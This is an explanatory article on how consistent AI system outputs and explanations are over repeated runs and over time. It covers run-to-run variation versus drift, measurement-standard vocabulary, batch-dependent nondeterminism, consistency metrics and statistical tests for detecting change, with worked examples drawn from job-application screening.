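# Temporal Stability of AI Outputs and Explanations: Repeated-Run Tests, Drift and the Rules for High-Risk AI

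## What does it mean for an AI system to be stable over time?

Temporal stability is the degree to which an AI system's outputs, or the explanations that come with them, stay the same over time for comparable inputs. A pocket calculator is completely stable, but a language model's answers can vary because it picks its words partly at random and because the company that runs it may change or replace it from one month to the next. Anyone who relies on such a system for decisions needs to know whether a different answer reflects chance or a change in the system.

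Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. On Monday a recruiter submits an application, which scores 71 out of 100. The stated reason is the applicant's six years of relevant experience. When the recruiter resubmits the same file a minute later, it scores 66, and the stated reason is a missing certificate. A month later it scores 58, and the stated reason is a gap in employment. If the company interviews everyone who scores 65 or more, the applicant qualifies for an interview on Monday but not a month later.

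The EU's AI Act classes software of this kind as a high-risk AI system, so it must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant entry, which covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Other entries cover uses in education and migration.

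### Three comparisons

A run is one submission of a fixed input, together with the output it returns. The two Monday runs use the same input a minute apart. The system has not changed in that minute, so the difference between their outputs is run-to-run variation.

This variation is large enough to matter in real screening. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four models scored each of 572 unchanged CVs seven times. With the language model GPT-6 Luna, a CV's score had a standard deviation of about 4 points out of 100, and 5.6% of verdicts differed from the CV's most common verdict. Shortlists varied far more, which the researchers measured by averaging each CV's seven scores, taking the top five CVs for each job as a reference shortlist, and counting how many of those dropped out in a single run. On average, 30% dropped out with GPT-6 Luna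 and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because both models score on coarse scales and produce many ties at the cut-off.

If a system scores the same input on Monday and again next month, the scores may differ because of drift as well as run-to-run variation. Drift is a change over time in the probabilities behind the answers, in explanations or in accuracy. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. This suggests drift but doesn't prove it, because the order of the questions also changed from day to day. Some papers use "drift" more loosely. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to differences between exact repeats, which are run-to-run variation and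 can occur without any change in the system.

A tester can also keep the time constant and make a small change to the input that should not matter. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, took invented résumés and made them wordier, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose or scrambled the layout, while keeping the qualifications identical. They then measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict on which of two candidates was better changed. It ran from 28.5% to 45.6% across small open language models. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found a much lower rate for consumer complaints. Two versions of one complaint in different writing styles led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. The two ranges are hard to compare because Priest told the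 systems in the prompt that under 3% of complaints end in a payment, and when nearly everyone gets nothing, most pairs of decisions agree whatever the writing style.

"Robustness" usually refers to this comparison of slightly changed inputs. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions from several branches of AI research and finds that they all centre on stable performance. Under these definitions, a system is robust to a disturbance if it performs about as well with it as without it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves "robustness" for disturbed inputs, tools or surroundings, and calls the repeatable behaviour of an undisturbed system "consistency". But *Lost in Vagueness* also cites a technical report that defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance under any circumstances,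 which would include the passage of time.

Robustness in this sense concerns how well a system performs, which can stay the same even when its answers change. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. If rewording makes a system fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its score doesn't drop, even though users would see different results on twenty tasks.

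A system's stability on one comparison is a poor guide to its stability on others. Laya, an open model that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, gave identical scores in all seven runs. Yet when the researchers added one line to a CV, with a name or a demographic attribute, between 12% and 24% of shortlisted candidates fell out of the top five. Laya was also close to chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. With GPT-6 Luna, the same edits displaced between 25% and 50% of shortlisted candidates, but repeat runs without edits displaced 30%, so much of that displacement may be ordinary variation between runs.

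### Single answers and the output distribution

An AI system can answer the same input differently each time, so researchers study its output distribution, which is the probability of each possible output for a fixed input and fixed settings. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, treat every output as a random draw from this distribution. The distribution depends on the exact model version, the prompt, any hidden instructions from the provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Drift is a change in the distribution itself, whereas run-to-run variation comes from repeated draws from the same distribution.

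Single answers mislead, as an invented example shows. A system responds to one fixed application with "invite" or "reject", and a tester runs it once in March and once in April.

| | Chance of "invite" in March | Chance of "invite" in April | The March run | The April run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ, distribution does not | 70% | 70% | invite | reject |
| Distribution differs, answers do not | 90% | 60% | invite | invite |

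In the top row, any difference between the two runs is due to chance. In the bottom row, the applicant's risk of rejection has quadrupled, but the tester has seen no sign of it. The chance that the two runs give different results is 42% in both rows. Without drift it is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, and with drift it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6. The tester can only tell the two situations apart by doing many runs in each period.

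A test also needs to state how long a period counts as "the same time". Most users reach a model through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it, and cannot see the software and hardware behind it. Tschisgale and Wulff sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no lasting trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for about a fifth of its variance. A tester who compared results from one weekday morning and one weekend night could mistake such a rhythm for a permanent change.

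### The vocabulary of measurement standards

Laboratories have long had the same problem, since two measurements of one sample seldom give exactly the same number. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses it in the ISO 5725 series, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, which divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the accepted value, and precision is how closely the results agree with one another under stated conditions. Repeatability and reproducibility are the two extremes of precision, with intermediate precision between them.

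| Term | In a laboratory | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same sample, method, operator and equipment, within a short time | Same input, settings and endpoint, minutes apart |
| Intermediate precision | Same laboratory and method over a longer time; operators, equipment or calibration may change | Same input, settings and endpoint, weeks apart; the provider may have changed the model or the machines |
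| Reproducibility | Different laboratories, operators and equipment | Different teams repeat the test with their own software, accounts or hardware |

The terms matter because the sources of variation add up. As *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out, the reproducibility variance is the variance between laboratories plus the repeatability variance:

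σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

The same calculation works with days in place of laboratories. If an application's score has a standard deviation of 3 points within a day, and its daily averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, then runs from different days have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. A tester who repeats a prompt for ten minutes measures only the 3-point variation within a day. In Part 3 of the series (2023), ISO notes that in chemical analysis the standard deviation under intermediate conditions may be two or three times the standard deviation under repeatability conditions. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for language models, but short tests can understate their variation too.

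AI papers don't always use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in their standard senses. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked two chatbots 15 questions about bird flu. Their "repeatability" is the similarity in meaning of 30 answers to one prompt, which fits the standard. Their "reproducibility" is the similarity of answers across five rewordings of the question, which is a changed-input comparison. GPT-5 scored higher on reproducibility than on repeatability. The ISO formula rules this out because reproducibility variance includes repeatability variance. The result probably arose because the researchers averaged the 30 answers to each wording before comparing wordings, which removes most of the run-to-run variation. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, asks testers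 to specify, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. AI papers would be easier to compare if they did the same.

The analogy has limits because ISO 5725 deals only with single values on a continuous scale and assumes that the measurement process is under control. A score out of 100 roughly fits this description of values, but a verdict such as "reject" or a paragraph of reasons does not. A tester also does not control an endpoint that another company runs.

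### When the world changes around the system

All these tests resubmit an old input, so they cannot detect a change outside the system. Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives, for instance when applicants start to write their CVs with AI help. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the employer's work moves to new software, for example, an application that deserved an interview last year may not deserve one now. A frozen model would still give that application the same score, so its accuracy can fall while its outputs stay perfectly stable.

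### Stable answers, stable explanations

The recruiter's three runs also produced three different reasons. Explanations of AI outputs take two main forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature or word a number for its contribution to the output, such as +12 points for experience and −5 for the missing certificate. A written explanation is the reason a language model gives for its own answer, like the ones the recruiter received. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and neither form is necessarily faithful.

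An AI system's outputs and explanations can both vary when the input stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, can rank features differently from one run to the next with the same trained model, even for predictions made with at least 90% confidence. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) finds that language models' written explanations can rank reasons differently when a query is repeated. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of criteria for explanations, separates agreement on identical inputs from agreement on similar ones and notes that few authors explicitly examine identical inputs.

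Answers and explanations can each hold or change, which gives four combinations:

| Answer | Explanation | Example | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 71 twice, both times for experience | The system is steady, though perhaps steadily wrong |
| Stable | Changed | 71 twice, first for experience, then for education | The explanation method is noisy, or the grounds of the decision have moved |
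| Changed | Stable | 71, then 58, both times for experience | The stated reason cannot account for the difference |
| Changed | Changed | 71 for experience, then 58 for an employment gap | Chance, or a real change in how the system judges |

An explanation can change while the answer stays the same, and a test that records only scores will miss this. It can happen for two different reasons. In the SHAP case, the model is fixed, so it makes the same prediction on the same grounds each time, and the variation comes from the explanation method. After an update, the new model may reach the old answer in a different way. *Unifying VXAI* points out that different models can make the same prediction on entirely different internal grounds. If the grounds have changed, a faithful explanation should change too, and one that stayed the same would mislead the applicant who asked for it.

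## How much do answers vary when nothing has changed?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a single different draw can change everything after it.

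At a temperature of T, a token i with the logit z_i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a screening model is about to generate the word that decides an application, and "invite" has a logit of 2 and "reject" a logit of 1. If every other token has a negligible probability, the probability of "invite" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.2. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit instead.

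Sampling can make a model's answers vary widely. In *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate one mixed restaurant review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The score was 0.4 in 63 runs and 0.5 in 18, and the rest ranged from 0.3 to 0.6.

Many recent models don't allow users to set the temperature to zero, an obvious way to reduce variation. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error at that setting, and *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra reject any temperature except the default. This restriction may make results less consistent. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), several models graded the homework of 23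 students five times. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4.1 gave only 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13.0%, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The two models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

### Why temperature zero does not remove variation

Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by an AI company, gives an example with three numbers:

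(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer doesn't have enough digits to store the sum of 10²⁰ and 0.1 exactly, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

A model's logits come from a vast number of such additions. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation for varying logits, that the chip's cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

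The order changes because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so one user's logits can shift slightly with traffic, even though no content passes between users.

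Such a shift is too small to overturn a lead like that of "invite" over "reject" above, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later near-ties split them further, and the most common text appeared only 78 times.

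The company's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The kernels are slower, though. On a smaller model, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with an improved kernel. *Exact on Paper* (2026) confirms the effect on graded tasks. With ordinary kernels, restarting the same server changed 24.56% of texts, 3.01% of the final answers in them and 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same requests in a different order changed slightly more. In batch-invariant mode, neither changed any text.

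Even with batch-invariant kernels, the same sum may come out differently on another type of chip or under another software version, and a large provider may route identical requests to different hardware. If it splits requests at random between two types of chip, the endpoint's output distribution is a mixture of the two chips' distributions, and users see ordinary run-to-run variation. If it then moves all traffic to the newer chip, the output distribution changes, which is drift.

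Users of an endpoint usually can't tell which of these causes is at work. For *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers sent identical requests again with the same seed, a number that is supposed to fix the random draws. Their own server reproduced all 34 outputs, but a hosted model reproduced none of its four, and they could not rule out that the service had ignored the seed. In *JevBench* (2026), however, three of the five hosted models gave identical answers to three repeats, as did all 22 models that the researchers ran themselves.

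Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose expressing this hidden randomness as a single number. They ran a hosted model 100 times per question at temperature zero, then looked for the temperature at which a small, fully controlled reference model varied about as much. The estimates were 0.075 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough, since one reference model gave 0.05 for GPT-4.1 nano and another gave 0.10. The researchers also cut off every answer after 32 tokens, a limit that would have made all 1,000 Feynman texts look identical.

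### Six scores on five answers

Researchers measure run-to-run variation in several ways, and the choice of score can change the conclusion. Suppose a system gives these five answers to one application:

1. Invite the applicant to interview
2. Invite the applicant to interview
3. Invite the candidate to interview
4. She should get an interview
5. Do not invite the applicant to interview

Four of the answers mean the same thing, and the fifth means the opposite.

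| Score | How to compute it | Full text | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rate | Share of runs that give the most common output | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Unique-output fraction | Number of different outputs divided by number of runs | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of all pairs of runs that match | 1/10 = 10% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each output | 1.92 bits | 0.72 bits |
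| Jaccard overlap | Words in both answers divided by words in either, averaged over pairs | 0.47 | – |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine between the answers' vectors, averaged over pairs | 0.90 | – |

Entropy is zero when all runs agree and reaches its maximum, here log₂ 5 or 2.32 bits, when all five differ. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine measures how close two embeddings are in direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses invented embeddings of two numbers each, which point at 0°, 0°, 10°, 30° and −20° for the five answers.

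The scores on the full text overstate the disagreement. Only one of the ten pairs matches exactly, although six agree on the verdict. Jaccard overlap also gives a higher score to an answer that reverses answer 1's verdict than to one that agrees with it. Answer 4 agrees with answer 1 but shares only the word "interview" with it, so their overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. Answer 5 reverses the verdict but repeats all five words of answer 1 and adds two, so their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

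Embeddings often solve the problem of paraphrase, but two texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if one contains a "not". In the invented example, the reversed verdict has a similarity of 0.94 to answer 1, while the harmless paraphrase has only 0.87. The average of 0.90 doesn't show that one applicant in five would be rejected. Dalla Pria and colleagues used cosine similarity for their chatbots' answers about bird flu, where reversed advice could be just as hard to detect.

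A tester who cares about decisions should therefore extract the verdicts and compare them. For longer answers, another language model can judge whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), between 1% and 7% of outputs at temperature zero differed as strings, but a model judge treated more than 99% as equivalent. But the judge can also vary. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that a judge rerun at temperature zero repeated between 93% and 97% of its own labels.

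Scores based on matching also discard information when the output is a number. They count 0.40 and 0.45 as a mismatch, just as they do 0.30 and 0.60. For the restaurant review, the standard deviation of the 100 ratings, about 0.06, is more informative than the exact-match rate of 63%.

Another weakness of the unique-output fraction is that it depends on how many runs the tester does. The Feynman test produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs, and no text appeared more than 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ more than 92% of the time. Yet the unique-output fraction is only 0.08, which makes the output look very stable.

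### Nicholson, and Atil and colleagues

This weakness affects the interpretation of Claire Nicholson's *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (January 2026), which calls run-to-run variation "baseline behavioural drift". Nicholson tested GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on a single local chip. The prompts ranged from open requests for advice to tightly constrained translations, and Nicholson ran each one 20 or 30 times.

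At temperature zero, the unique-output fraction was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.89 and 0.97. At a temperature of 0.7, both models gave a new text in almost every run, and the overlaps fell to about 0.5. In 30 runs, a fraction of 0.24 means about seven different texts and 0.09 about three, while a perfectly stable model would score 0.03. How often two runs differ depends on how the runs divide among those texts, so the fraction doesn't support Nicholson's conclusion that GPT-4o mini varies about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. The Jaccard overlaps are more helpful and suggest that most texts at temperature zero shared nearly all their words. Nicholson used only word-level scores, which can't show whether the remaining differences changed the meaning.

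The Llama result is also puzzling because the model handled one request at a time, so the batch size never changed. Serving software can also split a single prompt in different ways, which changes the order of additions, but Nicholson did not isolate the cause.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, separated text from answers. They gave five hosted models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Their main score is the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all ten runs agree. They computed it once for the full text and once for the chosen option. The results for GPT-4o, with a few solved examples in the prompt, show how far the two can diverge:

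| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same option in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path end where it started? | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Find the humorous edit of a band or film name | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

On the band and film names, almost all the variation was in the wording. In college mathematics, the chosen option changed at least once on half of the questions. Longer outputs were generally less stable, which fits the explanation above, since generating a longer text involves more near-ties. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest model on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical.

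Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. The study also reports a gap of up to 70 points, but this is between two scores that combine the results of all the runs. The best case counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For the model Mixtral in college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%, though no actual run scored that high or that low.

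Total agreement also becomes harder to reach with each added run. If a model has a 98% chance of picking its usual option on each run, three runs will all give that option 94% of the time, but ten runs will do so only 82% of the time. Total agreement rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

### Measurements on newer models

Atil and colleagues collected their data in February 2025, on models that are now old. Newer models can be very consistent on closed questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), between 92.3% and 100% of answers stayed the same over three runs, depending on the model. One model, JEV, gave the same answer on 98% of questions but returned exactly the same probability for that answer on only 45%. If a hospital sends every case below a probability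 threshold to a doctor, the same case could be sent on one run and not on the next, even though the answer is the same.

Consistency differs a lot between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions as particular respondents, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both questions, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.60 and 0.77.

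Overall accuracy is usually steadier than individual answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy standard deviations of at most about 3 percentage points over three runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of 25 problems at least once in three runs, but only 16 in all three. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run.

Open-ended questions produce the most variation. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models 100 customer comments and asked for the main reasons for feedback, the main complaints and the main feature requests, ten times each. They matched themes with similar names and then computed theme churn:

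churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Churn is 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers and M is the number that match. If two lists of five share two themes, the churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Claude Fable 5, the most stable model that returned enough valid answers, had an average churn of 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.88. When a theme appeared in both lists, its reported count differed by 8% to 25% on average, depending on the model.

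These churn figures depend heavily on the matching rule. In a second set of runs, Fable's churn was 0.55 under the standard rule, 0.36 under a looser one and 0.81 under a stricter one. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, churn fell from 0.77 when the system invented new categories in every run to 0.10 when it worked from a fixed list. The fixed list's advantage did not depend on the matching rule. Bagal and colleagues stress that the stable answers were not necessarily more accurate.

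### The Dice Roll Method

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a repeated-query protocol developed to study which brands chatbots recommend. A tester records the exact model version, sends the same prompt several times and scores each answer. The protocol splits the variance in scores into parts due to random sampling, prompt wording, the model, and the version or time, plus their interactions. It also combines several kinds of score, such as the number of brands, the overlap between lists and text similarity, because each misses something.

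The number of runs comes from a small pilot. Let σ_c² be the variance between the average scores of different prompts, and σ_e² the variance between runs of one prompt. With n runs per prompt, the reliability of the averages is

G = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_e² / n)

A common target is a G of 0.8, which requires n = 4σ_e² / σ_c².

G measures how well a tester can tell prompts apart, not how stable the answers are. For 250 different questions about brands, σ_e² was 0.080 and σ_c² was 0.414, so the number of runs needed, n, is 0.77 and a single run is enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, G was 0.27 even with five runs, and that estimate was too uncertain to determine how many runs were needed.

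The same holds in recruitment. Suppose the scores for one CV have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, about the figure for GPT-6 Luna in the screening test described earlier. If the applicants' average scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, the formula gives 4 × 16/256, or 0.25, so one run will separate most strong applicants from weak ones. If the finalists' averages have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the formula gives 4 × 16/4, or 16 runs.

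The evidence for the protocol is limited. All five datasets behind it come from Żatuchin's own research group, and a company he is affiliated with sells a product that uses the protocol. Żatuchin withdrew the fixed numbers of runs recommended in the first version, which were based on synthetic data used by mistake in place of the real data. In a test on three outside datasets, however, the variance formula's predictions held in 37 of 39 cases. The formula is standard in the theory of measurement, but nobody has yet shown that the protocol works beyond brand recommendations.

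A pilot with very few runs can also give a wrong estimate of the variation. In the engineering study, Claude Opus 5 at first did clearly better than Opus 4.8 on problems with a hidden flaw. The researchers repeated the test about a day later with the same prompts and model name, and the advantage disappeared. Opus 5's result fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 barely changed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* acknowledges that either the provider had changed the model behind the name, or three runs had understated how much Opus 5's answers vary.

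## How can a real change be told from random variation?

When Claude Opus 5's result on the engineering problems fell within a day, the drop stood out because it was larger than the differences between its earlier runs. Every test for drift relies on this comparison. A tester runs a fixed set of inputs several times for a baseline, repeats the runs later, and checks whether the gap between the two periods exceeds the gaps within them. Some gap nearly always appears, so the tester also has to work out how often chance alone would produce one that large.

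### A permutation test by hand

Suppose a screening system scores one application at 71, 66 and 70 in March and at 58, 62 and 60 in April. The averages are 69 and 60, a fall of 9 points. If the output distribution has not changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and any three of the six scores could just as well have come first. The number of ways to choose three scores from six is

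6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

A permutation test computes the fall for each of these 20 splits. The real split gives the largest fall, 9 points. The next largest, 6.3 points, comes from swapping the 66 and the 62. The one-sided p-value is the share of splits with a fall at least as large as the real one, here 1/20, or 0.05. If the 62 had been a 67, the real fall would have been 7.3 points, one other split would have given a larger fall, and the p-value would have been 0.10.

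With three runs per period, the one-sided p-value is never below 0.05, however far the scores fall. A tester who also wants to catch rises must count the mirror image of the real split, which raises the minimum to 0.10. Four runs per period allow 70 splits and a two-sided minimum of about 0.03. Ten runs per period allow 184,756 splits, so software usually checks a random selection of them.

The test makes no assumption about the shape of the output distribution, but it assumes that runs are interchangeable when nothing has changed. The daily and weekly rhythms that Tschisgale and Wulff found in GPT-4o break this assumption. Spreading both sets of runs over the same hours and weekdays reduces the problem.

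### Energy distance

Comparing averages misses some changes. If a system that always gave an application 65 points starts to give it 50 or 80 with equal probability, the average stays at 65. But if an interview requires at least 65 points, the applicant, who always qualified before, now qualifies only half the time.

Energy distance compares whole distributions instead:

D = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

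Here X and X′ are two runs from the first period, Y and Y′ are two runs from the second, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the scores are {1, 2} in the first period and {4, 5} in the second, the four distances between the periods are 3, 4, 2 and 3, which average 3. The two scores within each period are 1 apart. The energy distance is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4.

This is the unbiased form, which never pairs a run with itself. It averages zero when both samples come from the same distribution, so a single estimate can be negative. For {1, 5} and {2, 4}, it is 4 − 4 − 2 = −2. The same formula works for text if the tester measures the distance between the answers' embeddings.

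An energy distance of 4 means little by itself, so testers run a permutation test. The scores {1, 2, 4, 5} can be split into two pairs in six ways, and two of these give a distance of 4: the real split and the same split with the samples swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, even though the two samples don't overlap.

### How many runs a test needs

If each answer is simply right or wrong, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed in each period:

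n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the two-sided false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% correct takes about 686 answers per period, while detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200.

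Many published tests are far smaller. In simulations by Żatuchin, five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs.

The formula assumes independent answers, and repeated runs on one item are not independent. If a question is easy, the model will probably get it right every time, so the tenth run adds little to the first nine. The design effect measures this loss:

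design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same item. The effective number of answers is the total number divided by the design effect.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which implies a ρ of 1/3. With 70 questions and ten runs each, the design effect is 4, so the 700 answers count as only 175 independent ones. Even unlimited runs on those 70 questions would count as no more than 210, so the tester would need more questions to reach 686.

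The same problem arises when test items are related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of an average's uncertainty. Rewording a question doesn't create an independent item either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, puts each question in six wordings but counts all six as one unit.

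Testers can recover much of this lost precision by pairing, which means using the same items in both periods and analysing the change on each. Suppose applicants' average scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, and repeated runs on one application have a standard deviation of 4. A tester scores 50 applications once in each period. With different applications each time, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

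√(2 × (16² + 4²) / 50) = 3.3 points

With the same applications, the differences between applicants cancel out, which leaves

√(2 × 4² / 50) = 0.8 points

The paired test can therefore detect a shift about a quarter as large, if drift moves all applications by a similar amount. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller. But the 0.8 points apply only to these 50 applications, so a tester who wants to know how the system now treats applicants in general still needs a large and varied set of applications.

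### When a test finds no change

A high p-value doesn't show that a system is stable. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 independent questions correctly in March and 89 of another 100 in April. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 7.5, so the test could easily have missed a serious change.

Kaplan recommends that testers report such bounds and also check the test itself. In a null test, they compare two samples from the same unchanged model, and the difference should be close to zero. They then make changes of known size to see what the test can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The null tests showed no difference, and the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage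 points.

These checks also showed that a test can miss drift that appears only under settings it does not cover. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%.

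Kaplan used another language model as a judge to score the answers. A judge's biases largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but only if the judge stays the same. A judge that runs on a provider's endpoint can drift too, and the tester may mistake its drift for a change in the system being tested. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a test that uses human labels to separate drift in the judge from drift in the system.

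### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A tester who runs one every day on a system that never changes can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is 51%.

With a much stricter threshold, such as 0.05/365, the tester might miss a small, lasting change because no single day's result would be extreme enough to trigger an alarm. Retesting all the accumulated data each day doesn't work either. Ramdas and Wang explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) that someone who keeps adding data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will, with most common tests, eventually reject a true hypothesis.

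E-values let a tester check for a change as often as they like while limiting the chance of a false alarm. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It can be understood as the money held by a tester who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds that the output distribution has changed. If it hasn't, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality gives the stronger guarantee that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. A tester who raises the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they look.

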